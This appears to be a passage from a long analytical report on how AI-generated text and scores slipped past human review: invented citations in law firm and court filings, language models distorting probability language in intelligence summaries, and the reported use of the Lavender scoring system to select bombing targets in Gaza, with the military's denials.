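Half of the firms and government offices in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices, where a brief can reach a court without a second person reading it. Large firms and judges' chambers usually have rules, training and several readers for each draft, but some have also filed or issued documents containing false law. Their letters and sworn statements record who handled the text and why nobody caught the errors. All of the AI systems known to be involved produced prose.

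### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On 18 April 2026 Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the large New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, wrote to a bankruptcy judge to apologise for AI hallucinations in a motion the firm had filed on 9 April (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The firm represents liquidators tracing the assets of the Prince Group, which US prosecutors accuse of running forced-labour scam compounds in Cambodia.

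Dietderich's letter describes strict rules. Lawyers at the firm get access to generative AI only after completing two training modules, which teach them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the firm tracks who has finished. The office manual requires them to independently check every AI-generated answer and citation, including minor details. The firm also has a general citation review process that applies whether or not anyone used AI.

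Someone working on the motion broke the AI rules, apparently by using output without checking it. The citation review then missed the AI errors and other errors that people seem to have made. Dietderich did not name the drafters, the reviewers or the AI tool, or say whether the reviewers had opened the cited cases. He learned of the errors a week after filing, from Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm on the other side.

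The letter lists 42 corrected passages, 21 in the motion and 21 in five other documents. Many of the corrections fix wrong page or paragraph numbers, but Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These* (2026) points out that some quotations were not in the cases cited. Another correction removed a claim that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a court act "on an ex parte basis", meaning without hearing the other side. The firm's opponents had already objected that the Code contains no such permission, so the error concerned a disputed point.

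Judge Martin Glenn granted the corrected motion on 23 April, and his *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* does not mention the AI errors. The errors can explain only part of the two weeks between the original filing and the ruling, because the court also received two sets of objections and held a hearing in that time. Above the Law claims that the errors delayed the liquidators by "a couple of weeks". The *Memorandum Opinion Recognizing the BVI Proceedings as Foreign Main Proceedings*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, lists the firm as still acting for the liquidators in June.

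Boies Schiller has missed such errors in its own filings. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm's lawyers apologised earlier in the year for failing to catch errors in a filing against Amazon, after a lawyer at another firm on their side had used generative AI. AI Incident Database's *Boies Schiller Flexner LLP* also lists a July 2025 brief from the firm that allegedly cited a nonexistent case. The firm clearly has people who can check citations, but they had more reason to doubt an opponent's brief than a colleague's. The comparison is loose because different lawyers may have worked on each case.

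### Lacey v. State Farm

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, AI text passed from one firm to another before it reached the court. Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer, and her lawyers wanted documents that the insurer said were confidential. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to deal with the dispute. His order and the lawyers' sworn statements, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), give an unusually full account of what each lawyer did and assumed:

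| Lawyer | What he did | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Trent Copeland, partner at Ellis George | Prepared an outline using CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google's Gemini | His notes were accurate, and someone had checked the citations before filing |
| Keian Vahedy, associate at K&L Gates | Drafted the brief and checked the cases he had found himself | Someone had already checked the citations in the outline |
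| Ryan Keech, partner at K&L Gates | Gave general comments on the draft | The final stage would include a citation check |

Copeland was preparing for another trial, so he emailed the outline without mentioning AI. The K&L Gates lawyers worked on the draft, and then his firm took it back to finalise and file. On the day of the deadline, his assistant noticed that several versions were circulating, and the filing system was causing trouble. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

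K&L Gates had strict AI rules. It blocked AI research tools for lawyers who had not trained on them, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. The rules covered the use of AI tools, but this text reached Keech and Vahedy in an email from a respected colleague. Copeland had read the state bar's guidance and knew that he should check AI output.

Wilner wrote that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities, so he looked them up. He could not find one of the cases, or a long quotation attributed to another. He emailed the lawyers about both problems, and about two hours later they filed a new version that fixed them but left about six other AI errors in place. They had replaced the nonexistent case, supposedly from California, with one from Arizona, although the sentence it supported was still about California courts.

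Keech later explained that he had expected the problems to be limited to the two Wilner had found. But Wilner had checked only a sample of the citations. If he had looked up six and found two bad ones, for example, the same rate would mean nine bad ones in a brief with 27 citations. That estimate would be rough, since Wilner probably chose the authorities that mattered most, but two failures in a small sample were a good reason to check the rest.

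Even the check that Wilner then ordered had flaws. He told Copeland or Keech to review every citation personally, and both of them and Vahedy eventually swore that they had. In their statements, all three suggest the same two real cases to support the point that the invented case was supposed to prove, and all three miscite both. They place a 2001 Ohio decision in volume 9 of its series instead of volume 91, and they give a New York decision the abbreviation of a different series. These errors are small, but three people working separately would be unlikely to all make both. Copeland said that he had compared his findings with his colleagues'. The three signatures therefore provide less assurance than three independent checks would.

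Wilner refused to consider the brief, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 and denied Lacey's motion for the documents she wanted, although she was not at fault. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he accepted their apologies and thought the failure was collective.

### Expecting someone else to check

Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for the tendency of people in a group to do less because they expect someone else to act. Even people who aren't lazy can do this. In the earlier illustration, a $50 check of a citation saves an average of $490. If a colleague has already made that check, the chance that the citation is still wrong has fallen from 5% to 0.1%. A second check would then save an average of only $9.80, less than it costs, so a lawyer can sensibly skip it. But if the colleague hasn't checked, the lawyer who skips the check gives up the full $490.

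Let r be the chance that the colleague really did check. The second check is worth its cost when

9.80r + 490(1 − r) > 50,

which is true whenever r is below about 92%. The lawyer therefore needs to be quite sure before she skips the check. She could also just ask, which takes a minute. In *Lacey* nobody asked, and each lawyer's assumption about the others was wrong.

Adding readers may therefore achieve little if each relies on the others. In Skitka's flight simulations, a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error.

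The last person to read a brief may also have very little time to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a late-2026 ruling about a brief that cited invented authorities. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer who supports out-of-state colleagues in his own court. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

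The judge in *Couvrette*, by contrast, penalised the local lawyer for exercising no oversight. The Delaware result rewards candour, but if courts routinely accept late delivery as an excuse, local lawyers will have less reason to insist on seeing a brief in time to check it. A lawyer who receives a brief just before a deadline may have time to confirm that the cases exist but not to read them, though he can still ask the court for more time or refuse to sign.

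### Errors in judges' own rulings

Wilner found it frightening that he had almost put false authorities into a judicial order. A Georgia trial judge did, in a case that reached the state's Court of Appeals as *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). A woman wanted to reopen her divorce because she had not received proper notice of it, and the trial court refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Her former husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign.

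American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order. A judge may then wrongly assume that the lawyer has checked the law and that the other side will object to anything false. In this case the other side objected only on appeal. In her response brief, Lynch did not defend the two cases and added 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant, including one to support a request for legal fees. The appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined Lynch $2,500. The judges suspected that she had used AI but did not establish it.

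Two federal judges had to replace or withdraw their own rulings in July 2025. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix attributed false quotations to real decisions and misstated how some cases had ended. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools named organisations that were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. In both cases, lawyers for one of the parties pointed out the errors.

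The judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Charles Grassley in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, although his chambers prohibited it. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court records. Both judges wrote that a draft had gone out before their staff finished the usual review. If so, the drafts never reached the later reviewers, who had no chance to catch the errors. Neither judge's account fully explains how an unreviewed draft was issued in his name.

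Neals afterwards put in writing the ban on AI research and drafting that he had previously given his staff orally. That makes the rule clearer, but Sullivan & Cromwell also had a written rule and someone broke it. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. His staff must also print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. This is a useful safeguard because nobody can print an invented case from Westlaw, and a missing printout is easy to notice. But many of the errors in his July order concerned the parties and the wording of a state law, and checking printed cases would not have caught them. Catching those errors depends on the second clerk, who must read each draft before anyone issues it. The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance on AI at the end of July 2025.

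### Carelessness or polished drafts?

One explanation for these failures is ordinary carelessness. Busy people skipped or rushed checks long before AI. Another explanation is that polished AI drafts make reviewers less careful. Above the Law argues that as AI does more of the work, people join the process later and take "a slightly lighter red pen" to the output, but it offers no data.

Sullivan & Cromwell's reviewers missed human errors as well as AI errors. Half of the 42 corrected passages were in documents that the firm believes contained no AI errors, which suggests that its citation review was weak in general. If the polish of AI text were the main cause, reviewers should miss AI errors more often than human ones. The list of corrections can't be used to compare those rates, because it includes only errors that got through. The reviewers might have caught nine in ten human errors and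 only one in ten AI errors. Outsiders also have to rely on the firm's judgment of which errors were human. Two of the corrections replaced the subtitles of reports by the United Nations and Amnesty International. A person could have confused those reports with others, but a language model could also have made up the subtitles.

*Lacey* provides a better test because Vahedy, working on the same brief under the same deadline, checked the cases he had found himself but not those in Copeland's outline. General carelessness would not produce that pattern. Polish does not explain it well either, because the outline consisted of notes and bullet points. Vahedy's explanation was that he had once worked at Copeland's firm and knew its high standards. Lawyers facing sanctions have reason to present their mistakes as misplaced respect, but his account fits what he did. The persuasive text led Wilner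 to check, because he wanted to read the cases that seemed to support Lacey so strongly.

The rulings by Neals and Wingate are weak evidence that polished text makes reviewers miss errors, because the judges said the drafts were issued without review. A draft that looks finished may be easier to issue by mistake, but law clerks were writing such drafts long before they had AI.

The records therefore point mostly to misplaced trust in the person who handed over the text. They can't show how common the problem is, because outsiders found the errors in all of these cases, and there is usually no public record when a firm's own reviewers catch an invented citation before filing. Reviewers at these firms and chambers may catch most errors.

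AI has nevertheless made it riskier to trust a colleague's research without checking it. A case name with a volume and page number used to be good evidence that someone had found the case. A researcher might misread the decision or copy the wrong page number, but would very rarely invent a case. Lawyers who relied on a colleague's citations could therefore expect most of the errors they missed to be minor. A language model can produce a complete citation to a case that doesn't exist, so the same carelessness can now lead to much worse mistakes.

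## AI-written text in intelligence analysis

Ministers and generals who receive intelligence assessments usually can't see the raw reports behind them, whereas a judge can look up the cases a brief cites. The assessments also often concern events that haven't happened yet. These readers therefore depend on the words the analyst uses to express doubt. An AI tool that drafts or summarises assessments can mislead them by misstating that doubt, even if it invents nothing.

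### How an assessment expresses doubt

US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) and amended since. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. When analysts express a likelihood in words, they must use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
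|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Possible" is in neither set, and it could describe anything in the table.

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support that judgement. An analyst might judge a coup likely but with only moderate confidence, because most of her reporting comes from one ministry. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers easily confuse the two.

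Analysts must describe their sources, including each source's access, motives and possible bias, as well as the age of the information and the chance of deception. They must separate what a source reported from their own assumptions and conclusions.

In practice, most agencies used the same three confidence levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about the criteria for them, according to a research note written in 2019 and released in 2024 by the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff. Most products seemed to use "moderate" by default. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that analysts seldom use the seven-point scale because it is cumbersome. The practitioner also argues that it would often be enough for a reader to know that something was "likely, and more than probable", although the directive gives "likely"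 and "probable" the same meaning.

Analysts struggled to judge how likely an event was and to put that judgment into words long before they had AI to help them draft. Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's early analysis, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that analysts had a duty to decide how likely an attack was and then find language that conveyed "our exact judgment".

### How a fluent summary can change the judgement

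Suppose an analyst has to say whether a foreign army will move a missile brigade to a border base this month. She has three raw reports, all invented for this example:

| Report | Content | Note on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Paid informant | An army officer told him that a move this month was possible | The informant has seen no orders and was wrong about an earlier move |
| Allied intelligence service | The brigade may move to the base this month | The information comes from the same officer |
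| Satellite images | New fuel tanks have appeared at the base | The army installs tanks there every year before an exercise |

A language model might condense the reports into this sentence: "Multiple sources indicate that the brigade is likely to move to the border base this month, and satellite images show preparations under way." The sentence reads well and every part of it comes from a real report, but it turns one officer into "multiple sources" and "possible" into "likely", and it omits the informant's poor record and the annual exercise.

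A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the analyst started with a 20% chance of a move, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks the officer's remark is twice as probable if a move is coming as if it isn't, so it doubles the odds. The allied report repeats the same remark and adds nothing. The tanks add nothing either, because the army would have installed them anyway. The odds are therefore

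1/4 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 1/2,

which is a 33% chance, or "unlikely".

If she took the two reports as independent, she would double the odds twice and reach 1 to 1, a "roughly even chance". If she also didn't know about the exercise, she might think the tanks three times as probable before a move. The odds would then be

1/4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 3,

which is a 75% chance, or "likely". The missing caveats make the wrong word look right. If she doubts "likely" and goes back over the evidence as the summary presents it, she will find that it supports the word.

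An analyst working from the raw reports might write, "The brigade is unlikely to move to the border base this month. We have low confidence in this judgement because every report of a move comes secondhand from one officer." She could add that the new fuel tanks are consistent with the annual exercise.

Checking that the three reports exist would catch none of these errors, just as confirming that a case exists doesn't show whether a lawyer has described it accurately. Reading the reports and their source notes would catch all of the errors. At five minutes each, that takes 15 minutes for three reports but 25 hours for 300. An analyst with 300 reports could read only the ones that support her main judgement, but she would then miss any contrary report that the summary left out.

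### How language models interpret probability words

Models mostly rank probability words as people do, but they assign a higher probability to "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers 19 models gave for 11 expressions with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put "possible" at about 51% on average, and people at about 37%. These figures fall in different ranges in Directive 203, so someone replacing "possible" with an approved term would choose "roughly even chance" at 51% and "unlikely" at 37%.

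Some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, a split that is also lost in the human average. Nobody can tell from the word alone what the officer in the example meant. The analyst should quote the word, or ask the informant, before giving it a number.

Other words shifted less. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" were roughly five points higher per word than people's (the two averages add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people). The directive's bands for those words are 25 points wide, so a shift of that size would often leave a judgement in the right band.

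How a model interprets a word like "possible" may depend more on the claim it qualifies. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others in which models gave the same expression a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People showed the same tendency, but much more weakly. A model whose training text often describes an army as aggressive might therefore assign too high a probability to "possible" in a report about that army, though nobody tested that case.

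Earlier models also differed from people in how they interpreted expressions of probability. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's probability estimates differed from those of 123 survey respondents for 12 of 17 expressions, with a median gap of 15 points for "likely". When given lists of measurements and asked to choose a word for how likely the next one was to fall in a certain range, GPT-4 did better than random guessing overall but often chose the same word even as the probability rose.

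Models can use probability terms even less consistently when describing their own certainty. In one set of results in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), GPT-4o's "almost certain" corresponded to an average probability of 68% on science questions, slightly below the 71% for "I think". Directive 203 defines "almost certain" as at least 95%.

These experiments used single expressions or short answers. They give reason to expect a summary to change the strength of a claim, but they don't show how often a current model would turn "possible" into "likely" when it is given the original report. Telling the model to keep the source's wording might prevent much of the problem.

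In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), Nias, Aryal and colleagues studied longer text of the kind a commander might read. Raters scored 240 AI responses to questions such as whether an approaching object was a ship and whether to engage a hostile vessel. On a five-point scale, the responses averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for qualities such as plausibility and actionability, but only 2.4 for how openly they conveyed their assumptions, sources or reasoning.

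The raters agreed poorly with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, depending on which quality they were rating. The averages are therefore not very reliable, and an agency shouldn't assume that any given reviewer will notice weak sourcing in a draft.

### What agencies say they do

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans to build AI "coworkers" into analysts' software. He said they would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, but would not do analysts' thinking for them (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

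That division of labour will be hard to maintain. Analysts use key judgements to state how likely something is, and much of their thinking goes into choosing between "unlikely" and "likely". An automatic check against the standards could catch a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence. But it would accept the "likely" in the missile-brigade summary, because that is an approved term, unless it also compared the draft with the raw reports and their source notes.

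Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, apparently in 2025. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the report was written with no human involvement, while Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate it. Neither article gives the report's subject, its readers or the checks it went through. The event is evidence that the agency is willing to use AI to write reports, but it doesn't show whether the report was good.

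CIA director John Ratcliffe promised in a June 2026 speech to take "smart risks", experiment and correct course along the way (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He added that "only people can decide which path to follow". He did not explain how the agency would find out that it needed to correct course.

Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital systems which reward speed and easily readable output can gradually wear down analysts' restraint, and that this rarely shows up as an immediate error. The essay does not measure this effect. If the argument is right, an agency that waits for visible mistakes before correcting course will do so late.

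British agencies also use AI. Semafor reports that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was using it in 2024. That year the heads of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which oversees assessments for ministers, wrote that without AI they risked "drowning in data". They wrote this to introduce a study, commissioned by two British intelligence bodies, on how to tell decision-makers about AI's limits.

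### Studies with officials and analysts

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. The researchers, from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election. The officials received assessments supposedly based on an AI system for classifying data, but the system and its results were fictitious. The exercise therefore concerns officials' reactions to classifications more than to AI-written prose.

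Officials generally trusted AI more to detect an event than to work out its cause. They were also more willing to trust its results when other sources supported them. Checking other sources is sensible, but they have to be independent. In the missile example, the allied report seemed to confirm the informant's, but both came from the same officer.

Hughes and colleagues recommended that the office setting standards for British intelligence assessment develop standard terms for AI's limitations and decide when an assessment must disclose that AI was involved. They said assessments should stay readable for people without technical knowledge, with details of a system's performance available on request. They also recommended reviewing analysts' training needs, training decision-makers, offering short optional briefings before important decisions, and formally accrediting AI systems.

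Standard terms would help most if they covered what happened to the evidence as well as how the system performs. Readers could not have learned from "This tool is 90% accurate" that the missile-brigade summary had counted one officer twice. Making details available only on request is also risky, because most people in the experiment with the fictional model Theta never opened a source. Senior officials may be more diligent, but they are busier. A limitation that could change the decision belongs in the main text, where they will see it without asking.

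The CETaS exercise shows how a few officials reasoned about an imaginary system while researchers watched. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that being watched may have changed the officials' behaviour. The exercise can't show whether the same people would rely too much on a real system at the end of a long day.

*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports two pairs of experiments at the National Intelligence University in which people received recommendations from an AI agent. In the first pair, Hood varied how the agent presented its recommendations. People who did not consider themselves experts accepted significantly more of them when the presentation changed each time. This looks like misplaced reliance, because a change of layout is not evidence of accuracy. Hood recommends standardising the interfaces that analysts use.

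The second pair tested experienced professionals, who were more accurate when the agent's recommendations came with more explanation. They reported relying on the advice more, but they did not actually do so. They may instead have chosen better which advice to accept, which would be better-calibrated reliance. For example, an analyst who accepts 70 of 100 recommendations does better if 60 of those are right than if 50 are.

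Professionals were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whatever level they chose, and they disliked the agent less. Hood suggests that having the choice may matter more than the amount of explanation. The choice also seems to have made people engage more with the task, which could explain some of the gain.

Hood did the research during a fellowship in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It is better evidence about accepting or rejecting a recommendation than about editing a polished draft, where an analyst may have to notice one wrong word among several hundred.

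### Whether past accuracy can justify trust in a forecast

Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that good results on past questions justify trusting a system for some military tasks but not for others. If a system identifies enemy vehicles in photographs, someone can check its answers and retrain it when it is wrong. But if it predicts what an enemy commander intends, nobody can know the right answer when they have to act, and they may still disagree about it afterwards.

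Outcomes can also be misleading, because the best available plan may fail and another may succeed by coincidence. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. The number of missiles at a base is a puzzle, while what their owner will do if talks collapse is a mystery, perhaps because the owner hasn't decided.

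Pfaff adds that a good record can create danger. He cites an argument by Zerilli and others that people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails, so they are less prepared when it does. A system that performs very well on average may also do badly on rare events, which are often the ones an intelligence agency most needs to foresee.

People can score a system's forecasts, but it is difficult to get enough comparable cases. If a system calls 100 events "likely", between 55 and 80 of them should happen. Suppose 14 of 20 such events happen, or 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If 70 of 100 happen, the range narrows to about 61% to 79%, which lies inside the band for "likely".

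An agency could collect 100 forecasts about whether particular ships will leave port within a week, but it will never have 100 comparable ones about whether a nuclear-armed state will invade a neighbour. An enemy may also change its behaviour after learning how the system works. Pfaff's argument is therefore convincing for rare, high-stakes judgements, but it doesn't justify failing to record how accurate the system is on routine ones.

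Pfaff would judge the "fit" of the whole team of people and machines by whether it presents relevant information clearly, produces plausible and coherent explanations, and revises them as events unfold. But language models are very good at producing plausible, coherent explanations, including wrong ones, so a staff that judged fit by those qualities could mistake fluency for understanding. The staff would have to rely mainly on how well the team revises its explanations, and judging this again depends on a record of past performance, in this case the team's.

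Pfaff compares this kind of trust to that of a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison suits a commander who makes many small decisions and learns from each, but it is less reassuring for an agency that must warn of a surprise attack, because one miss may lose a war.

An analyst can check the facts a forecast is based on, even when nobody can check the forecast itself. If the forecast is that a brigade will move, she can find out whether the army installs fuel tanks every year and whether two reports come from the same officer.

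### The case for using AI

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read. Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could breach British standards, which require assessments to be comprehensive. They cite an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research.

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a day, one contains a warning, and an analyst has time to read 50. If she picks at random, she has a 5% chance of reading the warning. If a tool ranks the reports and puts the warning in the top 50 on 80% of such days, reading those 50 raises her chance to 80%. Real analysts don't pick at random, so the gain would be smaller, but could still be large. She also reads the original reports, which avoids the main danger of summaries, that they leave out caveats.

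An AI tool used to find reports can make omission errors. Hughes and colleagues warn that a tool tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same material while the relevant information lies elsewhere. An agency could reduce the risk by having analysts read a random sample of what the tool rejected. Even so, the volume of material is a much stronger reason to use AI for finding reports than for drafting key judgements, which are short and take little time to type.

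Human analysts also lose caveats. The Butler Review, an official British inquiry of 2004, found that several key judgements before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. In February 2026 the CIA announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 products from the past decade because they fell short of its standards and were not independent of politics (CIA, 2026). The president's advisory board had selected them from hundreds of reports, so politics may have influenced the selection too. Whether the original analysts were biased or the people who judged them were, AI is not needed to explain the bias.

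AI might even help preserve analysts' doubts. Another article in The Cipher Brief points out that a finished report usually omits the alternative explanations and source biases the analyst considered, and proposes using AI to keep a searchable record of this reasoning. Such a record would be valuable if each entry linked to the original report, but one that a model wrote afterwards to explain a conclusion could be as fluent and misleading as a bad summary.

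In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that US agencies could become obsolete unless they change how they work. The concern is reasonable, since rival states are adopting the same AI tools. That is a reason to test the tools quickly, but it doesn't show which tasks they do well.

The public evidence is mostly speeches, interviews, an exercise with an imaginary system and experiments outside daily operations, and very little of it comes from real intelligence work. Neither Ellis nor Ratcliffe gave an error rate for AI-assisted analysis or compared it with analysis by people alone. The lack of known failures is not very reassuring either, because few people read a classified assessment and none of them has the job of proving it wrong. Lawyers' false citations come to light because their opponents look for them and judges publish their findings.

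An agency could gather some of the missing evidence fairly easily, without waiting to see whether forecasts come true. It could give old raw reports to analysts and to an AI tool, ask both to summarize them, and count how many caveats, probability words and mentions of shared origins remain in each summary.

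## Lavender and target selection in Gaza

In April 2024 two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for bombing. According to *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an officer might spend about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. The IDF denies that AI selected targets. By all accounts, Lavender produced a score for each person and no prose, so fluent language does not explain any over-reliance on it.

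### What the officers described

Abraham's sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reprints most of the article. The officers said that in earlier wars, the army had marked only senior commanders to be killed at home. Someone first had to gather evidence of the commander's rank, get his address and find out when he was there. After Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it did not know who they were.

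Lavender reportedly filled that gap by rating almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the news site netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains the method, which researchers call positive-unlabelled learning. The software looks for what a few confirmed militants have in common and rates everyone else by resemblance to them. It has no confirmed civilians to learn from. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests clues that such a system could use, including frequent changes of phone or address, though war also makes civilians change both.

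Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the list reached 37,000 people at its peak but changed whenever the threshold did. On days with too few targets, officers lowered the threshold. At times the list included police officers and civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and concluded that it was right about Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. For alleged junior militants, the officers said, the only remaining identity check was confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. B. could do this by listening to the target's voice. He said he had "zero added value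 as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

The officers' accounts differ on how long this lasted. One said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two. Others said the army approved the lists after about two weeks and expanded their use later. The duration affects how many people received only the 20-second check.

### The Israeli military's reply

*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), reprinted by the AI Incident Database, is the IDF's reply to the Guardian, which had also reported on Lavender. The IDF said it had no AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

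The IDF said such systems only help analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. Its procedures also require a separate assessment of each target's military value and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF said it does not strike when that harm would be excessive, and it denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Parts of both accounts could be true. The IDF may require an independent examination that officers under pressure did not carry out, and a database that combines intelligence sources can also contain scores. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the accounts conflict on whether software predicted who was a militant and whether the army excused officers from examining each case.

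### What other evidence supports the claims

| Claim | Evidence for it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated people by their likeness to known militants | The six officers and a 2023 lecture by a Unit 8200 commander | It does not use AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| Officers used Lavender widely during the war | The six officers and another writer's sources | Analysts use a database as one of several tools |
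| The list reached about 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | No such kill list exists |
| A sample check found 90% accuracy | Anonymous officers | Its reply to the Guardian gave no accuracy figure |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds checking that a target was male | Anonymous officers | Analysts examine every target independently |

The best evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources is a lecture from February 2023. In it, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or one based on the same technology. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial, but it took place before the war, and the speaker said people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army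 used such tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

Sophia Goodfriend writes in the London Review of Books that her own sources confirmed that Lavender was widely used. That supports the claim about use, but not the 90% or 20-second figures. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

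In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. One of the soldiers helped develop Lavender, according to The National (2026). The film adds testimony, but Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they had already used some of it in earlier news reports, so some of the 24 may be among the original six.

The IDF rejected the film's allegations and said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. In a longer rebuttal in October, it again denied letting AI select targets (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). It also called the testimony uncorroborated and the witnesses junior (i24NEWS, 2026, *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'*). A junior officer may well misunderstand army-wide policy, but he should know how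 long he spent on each target and what he checked.

Later publications often repeat the original claims without adding evidence. For example, the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) attributes its statement about poorly checked targets in Gaza to media investigations. Counting it as separate confirmation repeats the mistake of the analyst who counted one army officer as two sources.

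### What 90% accuracy would mean

If 10% of Lavender's 37,000 marks were wrong, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. The army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake. The figure also leaves out civilians who died in strikes on correctly identified militants. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Under such a policy, even a list with no errors could lead to more civilian deaths than militant deaths.

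The estimate of 3,700 assumes that the sample represents the whole list. If it does, chance adds only moderate uncertainty. For example, if the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correctly listed, the true error rate was probably between 6.6% and 13.4%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

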